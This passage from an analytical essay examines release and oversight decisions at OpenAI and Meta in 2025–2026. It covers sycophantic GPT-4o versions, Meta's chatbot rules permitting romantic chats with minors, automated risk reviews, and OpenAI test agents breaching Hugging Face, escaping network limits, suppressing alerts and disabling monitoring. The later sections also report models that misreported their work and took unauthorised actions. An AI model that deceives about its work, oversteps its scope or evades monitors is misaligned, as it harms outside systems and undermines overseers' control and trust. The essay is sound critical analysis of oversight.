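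A warning could instead have led to a short delay and a specific test. Testers could have given HH and the existing version the same fifty bad business plans and counted how many each one praised. That might have taken an afternoon, and it would have replaced an impression with a figure to compare with the A/B results. The delay would have done little harm, because the existing version was already running. In 2024, leaders had agreed in advance to use an older version if the tests were alarming. OpenAI's review of the 2025 launch mentions no similar agreement about what would make it keep the older version.

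### The rollback to a version with the same fault

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started right away, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

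The rollback was quick, but the version it restored, called GG, was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, and GG, from late March, was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by returning to an older version. In its review, OpenAI described the restored version only as having "more balanced responses".

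Bringing back GG was also a release decision, and this time the chief executive had publicly acknowledged the defect. The choice may have been reasonable, since GG was better than HH and an older model would have had other faults. But OpenAI did not explain in its review why it accepted the remaining sycophancy.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The HH version was in use for less than a week, so it cannot explain most of these cases, and the versions before and after it matter more. By February 2026, thirteen lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides and other harm to users had been consolidated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

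### What OpenAI promised

In its review of 2 May, OpenAI committed itself to several changes:

- approving a model's behaviour explicitly at each launch, and treating made-up facts, deception, unreliability and personality as possible launch blockers
- blocking a launch on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good
- adding tests for sycophancy, improving its offline and A/B tests, and checking models more closely against the Model Spec
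- giving more weight to hands-on testing in final decisions
- sometimes letting volunteers try a model before launch
- announcing even small updates and explaining their known limitations

The commitment to act on testers' impressions was the most important, because it directly addressed what had gone wrong in April. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

Commercial pressure to please users continued after the review. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers when users protested. That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. It cited falling use, but according to the Wall Street Journal, officials had said in internal meetings that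 they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

### Whether it kept the promises

OpenAI has improved its tests. In October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, it published baseline results on emotional reliance and mental health in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. It then released a public set of tests, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), that covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. OpenAI has said GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

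Outside evidence supports this. In August 2026 Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as roleplay about suicide. Transluce had help from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI later chose it as one of its embedded assessors, so it is not completely independent.

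OpenAI also became more open about small updates. It had not announced the April 2025 update in advance, and admitted that its release notes had too little detail. In August 2026 it issued a safety document for an update to GPT-5.6, with its first dedicated tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on the next update, covered mental health, made-up facts and deceptive behaviour towards users.

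The evidence on launch blockers is mixed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra described a "blocking alignment evaluation process", a set of tests of the model's behaviour that staff must complete before internal use. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a major launch, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not always honest about what it had done, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. But the model had done badly on tests that measured this problem, so the case did not test OpenAI's promise to act on testers' impressions when the scores look good.

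OpenAI released the next version in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A system card passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1's release. OpenAI disclosed the fault, and it may have been milder this time, but the passage does not show how severe it would have had to be to block the launch.

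On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. This was a smaller release and a closer comparison with April 2025. The new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. It also scored lower on health questions, according to figures Infobae took from OpenAI's safety document.

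| Test | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The drop on MentalHealthBench is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the old version's score is equally uncertain, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference.

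OpenAI published these declines, as it had promised. But it gave the rates of factual error only in a chart, and its announcement had no comparative results for the reduction in flattery, as the technology site Mixed pointed out. OpenAI had given good scores more weight than an unmeasured worry in April 2025, but in October 2026 it accepted worse scores in exchange for an improvement in tone, for which it published no measurements. That may have been a good trade, because flattery can do harm that a test of factual accuracy does not detect. But in 2025 OpenAI had listed made-up facts as a possible reason to block a launch, so somebody should have formally accepted the higher error rate before the update was released.

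## Meta's approved chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta disowned passages that its own staff had approved. The rules came with a list of approvers, whereas OpenAI did not name who approved its flattering version of GPT-4o when it explained why it had released the model.

### What the rules covered

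The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It listed legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, as its approvers, according to the Reuters report, which Dawn republished as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

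The rules allowed chatbots to talk romantically with children and admire a young child's appearance, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed some arguments that demeaned people because of their race, and false claims about public figures if the chatbot added a disclaimer. Meta did not necessarily prefer the answers that the rules allowed.

Approving such rules differs from approving a release because the rules determine what counts as a defect. Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot flirts with a user who says he is fourteen. Under the Standards, she should mark the conversation as acceptable. She then has nothing to escalate, and anyone who later reviews the release sees no reported defect.

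Meta confirmed the document was genuine. The company said that after Reuters sent questions in early August, it had removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said these were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised content about children and sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders cannot verify what it removed.

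### What Meta may have meant by an error

Someone may have put bad examples into the document without any approver noticing. Or the approvers may have read and accepted them, and Meta may have changed its mind once the public found out. An accidental error wouldn't usually include an age limit, so the limit at 13 suggests that whoever wrote the passage had thought about what to allow, but it doesn't show whether the approvers had.

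The list of approvers made Meta's explanation harder to accept. In his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Senator Markey called the inclusion of the passages "inexplicable" and pointed out that Meta had used the guidelines internally without correcting them. State attorneys general, in a joint letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), treated the policy as poor judgement by Meta.

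Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that a platform that lets a user post something troubling is in a different position from one that produces the material itself. This distinction may help explain how staff came to accept such material. People who have spent years deciding what users may post could apply the same tolerant standard to a chatbot without noticing that the company is now the speaker. Nothing published so far shows whether this happened at Meta.

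### What a list of approvers proves

The list shows that the Standards were company rules and which departments were responsible for them, so Meta could not easily blame a contractor or an unfinished draft. An investigator would also know where to start asking questions, particularly since the chief ethicist was one of the approvers.

The list of approvers does not show that each of them read the passages on children, or that nobody objected to them. Some may have approved a version without those passages, since a long rulebook changes often and the list at the front can stay the same when the text changes.

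Adding approvers can make close reading less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of four approvers has a 30% chance of reading a given page closely, and that a close reader has an 80% chance of stopping a bad rule. Each approver then has a 24% chance of stopping the rule, and the chance that it gets past all four is 0.76⁴, or about 33%.

But people may read less carefully if they expect colleagues to catch mistakes. If each approver's chance of reading closely falls to 10%, all four will miss the bad rule about 72% of the time. One approver with sole responsibility for the pages on children, and a 70% chance of reading them closely, would do better, missing the rule 44% of the time.

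Approvers also look for different problems. A lawyer may check the passages on public figures for defamation, while an engineer checks whether contractors can apply the categories consistently. Both can do their jobs well and leave the pages on children to someone else, so those pages may go unreviewed. Meta could have reduced this risk by assigning each section to a named person and giving all the approvers a short list of the most contentious examples, with space to record objections.

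None of this would have helped if the approvers had read the passages and agreed with them.

### Staff warnings in the New Mexico records

Some of Meta's safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots by early 2024. Their messages became public through a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought in 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta resisted handing over its chatbot records, arguing in October 2025 that chatbots were outside the scope of the case and that producing the records before the trial was "entirely infeasible". Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November.

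Some of the records became public on 26 January 2026. The table lists the main ones, as described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), and shows how directly each one reports a person's view.

| Date | Content | Source of the words |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Letting adults create romantic AI characters under 18 is not "advisable or defensible" | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, in his own message |
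| January 2024 | Safety staff should push to block such characters because they sexualise minors | Antigone Davis, global safety head, replying to Sinha |
| February 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wants to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults using under-18 characters for romance | An unnamed employee relaying his view |
| 20 February 2024 | Zuckerberg wants rules "less restrictive than proposed", based on choice and non-censorship | A summary of a meeting |
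| March 2024 | Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls for the chatbots | Messages between two employees, one of whom attributes this to leaders of the generative AI group |
| Date not reported | Sexual use could become the main use of AI companions by teenagers, which would be unwise | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, in his own email |

Sinha's and Davis's messages are strong evidence that senior safety staff saw a problem around the time the companions launched. The evidence about Zuckerberg is less direct, because the filing cites no message or memo that he wrote. An employee's report of what other managers said he had decided could be wrong, since managers sometimes cite the chief executive to end an argument. Still, the employees were writing at the time, before New Mexico had asked for chatbot records, so their messages are better evidence than recollections two years later.

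The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone replied that the attorney general was cherry-picking documents, and that even these showed Zuckerberg had told staff to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18.

Stone's reply is fair on the point Sinha and Davis had raised, because the direction attributed to Zuckerberg was what they wanted. It does not address the claims about parental controls, or the March 2024 messages in which employees described work on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be available to users under 18. Those messages also make it less likely that the passages in the Standards were a mistake, since other staff were apparently working towards a similar policy. But this link is an inference, because the published accounts of the messages do not mention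 the Standards.

The direction did not prevent the problem either. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters and offered sexual roleplay to users of all ages. If Zuckerberg had ordered staff to prevent such characters, somebody failed to carry out the order or to check that it worked. A useful decision record would have named the person responsible for implementing the restriction and the test to confirm before launch that it was in place.

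In February 2026, while the case was before a jury, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* reported on tests of an unreleased product. If Meta held the product back because of the results, its testing worked as intended.

### The judgment on chatbots

Meta changed its chatbots before any court required it to. It blocked romantic conversations with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm*. In January 2026, it removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version.

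On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a public nuisance in New Mexico and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm. A jury had already imposed $375 million in penalties over how Meta described its platforms' safety. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) discusses chatbots in only a few paragraphs. Biedscheid thought Meta should have expected teenagers not to use chatbots as instructed. He observed that the company had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers got around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" at how they used chatbots.

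He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with minors. He made no finding about the Standards or about who had approved them, so the ruling does not settle whether the passages were an error.

Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor because the proposal did not make clear what the monitor would measure or by what standard. Meta must instead file a written report on its compliance every six months for five years. The company will therefore write the main record of whether its chatbot restrictions work, although the state can challenge that record in court. Meta said it would appeal and that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones,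 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

### Automating the risk review

A few months before the Standards became public, Meta was planning to reduce human involvement in a separate check, its risk reviews of new features. Teams of reviewers had long examined features for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (May 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

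Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" that identified risks and set requirements for launch. According to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports*, the automated reviews could cover sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

The main argument for automating reviews was speed. A company that constantly updates its products sends its reviewers many harmless changes, and a small menu change may wait behind a difficult question about children. If software clears the easy cases, people can spend longer on the hard ones. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complex issues. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* noted that products in the European Union would go through a separate process.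 Meta also thought that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas.

Critics doubted that the savings were worth it. A former Meta executive warned of "higher risks", according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025). The campaign group EPIC, in *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, pointed to the company's sexualised chatbots and the particular danger they posed to children.

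In a questionnaire, a product team can report only what it knows or thinks to mention. For example, a team might give a chatbot a longer memory and truthfully answer on the form that the feature is not for children. A reviewer who had worked on age checks would know that many teenagers claim to be adults, and might ask what happens when one of them confides in a chatbot that remembers everything. Software could flag the same issue if someone had programmed it to, or if its model could infer that the issue mattered. But if the team's answers also determine whether a case counts as low-risk, a problem the team has overlooked may never reach a human reviewer.

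The automated system could still leave better records than the old one. It can store each question and answer with a timestamp, along with the requirements it set. An investigator could then see whether a team had disclosed a defect, which the list of approvers on the Standards does not show. Human review is also not always hard to improve on, given that Meta's staff approved the Standards.

Meta went ahead with at least part of the plan. In October 2025 Michel Protti, a senior privacy and compliance executive, told employees that the company was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because technology could now handle routine work, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). Meta did not say how many jobs it cut, but The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that more than 100 employees were affected, most of whom had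 reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Protti said that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". To check this, outsiders would need to know how many serious problems the old and new review systems had each missed.

The New Mexico judgment dealt with a lack of human review elsewhere at Meta, in its reports of suspected child abuse material. A state investigator testified that about 75% of Meta's reports for New Mexico required a warrant before officers could open them, because nobody at the company had looked at the contents. He described most of the reports as "junk tips". Biedscheid ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new material involving New Mexico users before sending it.

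## OpenAI in 2026: staff warnings before the Hugging Face breach and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models would come out on time. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had found problems with the model's behaviour.

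### The emails to executives

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) made the exchange public on 29 September. According to the full article, which DT Next reprinted, the reporters had seen messages in which the employees raised their concern. The employees also said that OpenAI added no security measures in response, but that claim rests on their word, and they spoke without the company's permission to a newspaper that is suing OpenAI over copyright. The emails were written before the breach, so hindsight cannot have shaped them, and they are better evidence of what executives were told than most of the later testimony about the old safety board.

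Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. None of the remarks in the article disputes the exchange with the two employees.

If the employees' account is right, those executives received the warning in full and gave the launch schedule priority. The article does not name them. Other employees said that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. These statements do not establish who answered the emails.

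It is also unknown whether the warning reached the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on releases, or the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees them. Either could have asked for better monitoring if it had known. The executives may have thought the matter was theirs to settle, as Mulloy did with the O-rings, and seen no reason to pass the warning on. The advisory group must put its reasoning in writing, so its papers on the models OpenAI released in that period should show whether it considered how well staff were monitoring the tests.

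The reported reply gave a reason to move quickly but no reason to think the monitoring was good enough. The executives may have had a better argument than the schedule. The tests measured how dangerous the models were, so postponing them would have delayed finding out. An executive could also have believed that close monitoring was less urgent because OpenAI had designed the test environment to be isolated.

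Two employees also told the Times that colleagues had for months raised concerns about testing, and had asked about vulnerabilities in software the company used to manage safety day to day. They said OpenAI had dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. "Too slowly" implies that OpenAI did act on some of them, and a dated list of concerns and responses would show which.

Outsiders who reported security flaws described similar treatment. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security risks, said his team's report languished in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, all of whom responded. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron said OpenAI had at first objected to their methods. Stuckey later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Pusateri said OpenAI had acted immediately on the flaws that independent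 researchers reported. Wardle's case suggests that a formal channel may work worst for people who know nobody inside the company.

### What staff had noticed by July

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. The report is the company's own account, but it includes several admissions that OpenAI had little reason to invent. The table shows who noticed what.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
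|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | Unclear whether the team told anyone senior |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline and made fixes; tests resumed on 7 July |
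| 11–13 July | Staff did not detect the intrusion into Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had breached its systems | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the breach | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment |

The breach came about six weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI wrote that on 5 and 6 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Responders handling an alert had identified the board on 27 June, at least eight days before those leaders knew about it.

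The on-call staff's decision in June not to stop the run is easier to defend than it looks, because they saw hacking in a test of hacking, which might well have seemed normal. Someone who also knew that agents had already reached the internet in May would have had more reason to stop it. OpenAI had staff who knew of each observation, but the report does not show that anyone connected the two before the breach. OpenAI said such behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it could take expertise from several teams. NASA had left O-ring erosion out of its anomaly log for much the same reason.

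OpenAI also had evidence that apparently nobody had read. It stores the reasoning that models write out as they work. After the breach, staff reviewed the reasoning from one training run and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI therefore had records of the defect before the breach, but no one had identified it.

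The report supports the main point of the two employees' warning. OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than on research. It estimated that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because engineers made it after they knew what to look for, but OpenAI was in effect admitting that better monitoring would have made a difference.

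In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. More monitoring would help with the missed signs, but on 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and the people who received the alert made a judgement.

After a test in June continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop, OpenAI changed its rule for deciding when to pause an activity. It now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff who respond cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule will interrupt some harmless research, and researchers who lose a night's work to false alarms may press for less sensitive monitors.

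Two outside groups, METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, assessed the models' behaviour during the incident. By OpenAI's description, their task did not include how managers had handled earlier warnings. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI's outside lawyers with the investigation. Courts often let a company withhold work done for its lawyers, so records of that work may stay private. Axios reported that state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents. California's lawsuit alleges that the company ignored or missed the warning signs. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

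### How long outsiders waited

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the same day it linked its agents to the breach, and it informed the public the next day. Disclosure took much longer in two other cases.

The first incident involved an unreleased model that OpenAI had praised in May for its mathematics. The model posted some test results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. Staff logged this and other misbehaviour, withdrew the model from internal use, improved its safeguards and put it back into use. OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. For two of those months, people who had read about the model's achievements in mathematics had no way to know about its misconduct.

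The second incident was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent gained access to a government Medicare site in June. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the government on 10 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that became known after the Hugging Face breach.

The Australian delay had two parts. From June to August the company apparently did not know about the incident, so the remedy for that part was better monitoring. The company learned of it in August, but the Australian government did not find out until 10 September, at least ten days and possibly as many as forty later. A company needs some time to establish what an agent reached and whom to contact, but a website's owner cannot look for damage or close the security gap until someone tells it.

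The reporting process that OpenAI was introducing in September might not prevent a repeat, because it allows extra time for cases involving other organisations, even though outside victims need to know most urgently. A separate, shorter deadline for telling the victim would deal with this without forcing the company to publish details it had not yet checked.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with limits

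OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra during the same weeks. By late August it had delayed the release while it re-examined its safety practices. On 1 September it announced that the model was rated Critical for cybersecurity, and early that month it released Astra with limits on access to the model's hacking abilities.

A rating gives a release review a definite result to act on. OpenAI had described the Critical level in advance, testers had measured the model against it, and the Preparedness Framework required safeguards as a result. The two employees' warning, by contrast, concerned testing conditions and had no score.

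OpenAI's rule for Critical models in development takes effect too late to cover the tests that produce the rating, since a developer usually has to test a model to find out that it is Critical. The agents in July attacked outside systems during a test of this kind. To close this gap, the developer would have to contain any strong new model as if it were Critical, at least until the results came in.

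The reviewers also had reason to ask how Astra behaved because, on 19 July, agents running on another model from its family had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI pointed out that this was a distinct model with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That difference is relevant, but it means Astra's safety depends heavily on its post-training and the tests that followed.

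Limiting access deals mainly with misuse by people, and does much less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes how the company applied such limits to a later model. On 5 November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, and planned to extend it to all approved members of the same programme within weeks. The company said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high in severity. The argument for releasing such a model is that defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers find them.

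OpenAI has published its explanation of the Astra decision and the results in its system card. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members agreed or what they knew about the summer's incidents. OpenAI released the model after learning of the Australian case but before telling the Australian government.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled

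Less than a month later, OpenAI withheld Astra's successor. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with Maxwell Zeff of the Wall Street Journal. Passages from Zeff's report appear in thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas:

- **Deception.** The model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.
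- **Scope authorisation.** It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

The second fault resembles the conduct that led to the July breach. By September, OpenAI was measuring similar conduct in a release candidate and treating a bad result as a reason not to launch. Researchers found the problem in internal testing and raised it, and OpenAI gave it more weight than the October launch date.

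Altman told CNBC that the decision to withhold the model was in the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. It is not clear who made the decision. Neither Jain nor Altman mentions the Safety Advisory Group in the remarks that thezvi quotes. Deception and exceeding instructions are also not among the capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so OpenAI may have used another procedure.

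Jain's quoted remarks contain no scores, so it is hard to tell what standard OpenAI applied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older model took unauthorised steps in 2 of 200 test tasks and the new one did so in 9. The difference is a little more than twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and a rule that a new model must be no worse than its predecessor would block the launch. If the older model's figure were 9 and the new one's were 8, the new model would pass, although it misbehaves almost as often as the one that failed. Comparing a model with its predecessor detects deterioration, but is an adequate test only if the predecessor was good enough. A fixed limit could block both new models, if the company set it before seeing the results.

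OpenAI does not seem to withhold a model over every deterioration, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though that model's reports on its own work were less candid.

The cancellation was separate from a pause in training that began a week earlier. On 20 September a research model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's later account. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models. The company hoped to train Astra's base model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6.

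The public can learn less about a cancelled release than a completed one, because a developer need not publish a system card for a model it never releases. Public information about GPT-6.1 Astra comes mainly from an executive's interview, a television remark and press reports. Publishing the test results would help other developers, who may be training models with the same faults, and would let outsiders check whether OpenAI later applied the same standard to GPT-6.2.

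### Safety cases

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases are usually arguments about whether a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI used them for an earlier decision, whether to continue training.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars of the guidelines. The first is alignment training. Developers should clean up training tasks, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reassuring reasoning. The second pillar is containment, which developers should check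 by repeatedly attacking their own systems. The third is monitoring, with a live system that can page someone and pause a run automatically.

The guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage. This would have done little to help the on-call staff in June, but it would have let investigators trust later that the transcripts showed what the agents had written.

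A simple safety case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a team wants to continue a training run for two weeks. It claims that serious harm to outsiders is unlikely, and supports this with three estimates, all invented here:

1. There is a 10% chance that the model tries to leave its test environment.
2. If it tries, there is a 5% chance that it gets out.
3. If it gets out, there is a 20% chance that staff fail to notice in time.

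Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one chance in a thousand. The team would attach evidence for each estimate, such as behavioural tests, attempts to break the containment and drills with the monitors.

A reviewer can now see how each new fact affects the argument. If someone reports that agents in the run have already reached the internet, as a team at OpenAI observed in May, the first two estimates are useless, because the model has already tried to get out and succeeded. Only the third estimate remains, so the risk is one in five and the whole case rests on monitoring, which the two employees had complained about. There was no obvious place to record the May observation without such a document, whose maintainer would have had to change a number or explain why not.

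The multiplication is also valid only if the barriers fail independently. A model that can get out may also be able to interfere with the monitors. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If a model that gets out evades the monitors 80% of the time, the original risk rises from one in a thousand to four in a thousand, even though the results of the separate containment tests are the same.

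Numbers like these can create false confidence, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new kind of model will try to escape, and a team that wants to continue can find a favourable figure. OpenAI conceded that new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Even so, a reader can challenge a written estimate. It would help if someone outside the team had to write the best case against continuing, and if the decision-maker received both that case and the team's estimate.

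The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment or public release. A safety case of this kind therefore would not have determined whether GPT-6.1 Astra was launched, but it could have shown earlier that training was making the model less honest.

### What changed in November

In its statement of 18 November on safety reviews before each new stage, OpenAI also wrote that it was introducing safety cases and now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It accepted that this would slow its releases. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI mainly assesses what a model can do and whether the safeguards are sufficient. With the new evidence, a release review also covers what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

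OpenAI had also built Control Room, a system that its *Safety* page dates to 9 November. IT之家 reported that it can halt further output from a research job within 35 seconds of a command. It operates in the shared systems that run the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own shutdown. The system addresses a need OpenAI had identified in August. But a faster shutdown would not have changed the decision in June, when responders let the test continue because they did not think it needed stopping.

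The embedded assessors who were announced that month may be able to examine such judgements. ITPro reports that they can receive unreleased models, source code, monitoring systems and documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs, and can talk to the staff responsible. Apollo Research will see records of behaviour that monitors flagged and of how staff intervened, the kind of records that would document a decision like the one on 27 June. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds. OpenAI has written rules on assessors' conflicts of interest and on when they may publish.

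OpenAI's latest proposals would extend some of this to its competitors. Altman and Brockman suggested that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December. They argued that common standards would stop cautious companies from losing ground, and cited OpenAI's pause in training as a costly decision made without knowing what others were doing. They did not specify who would enforce the limits. They also wanted to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. However, OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

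### Did the process work, or did the incidents?

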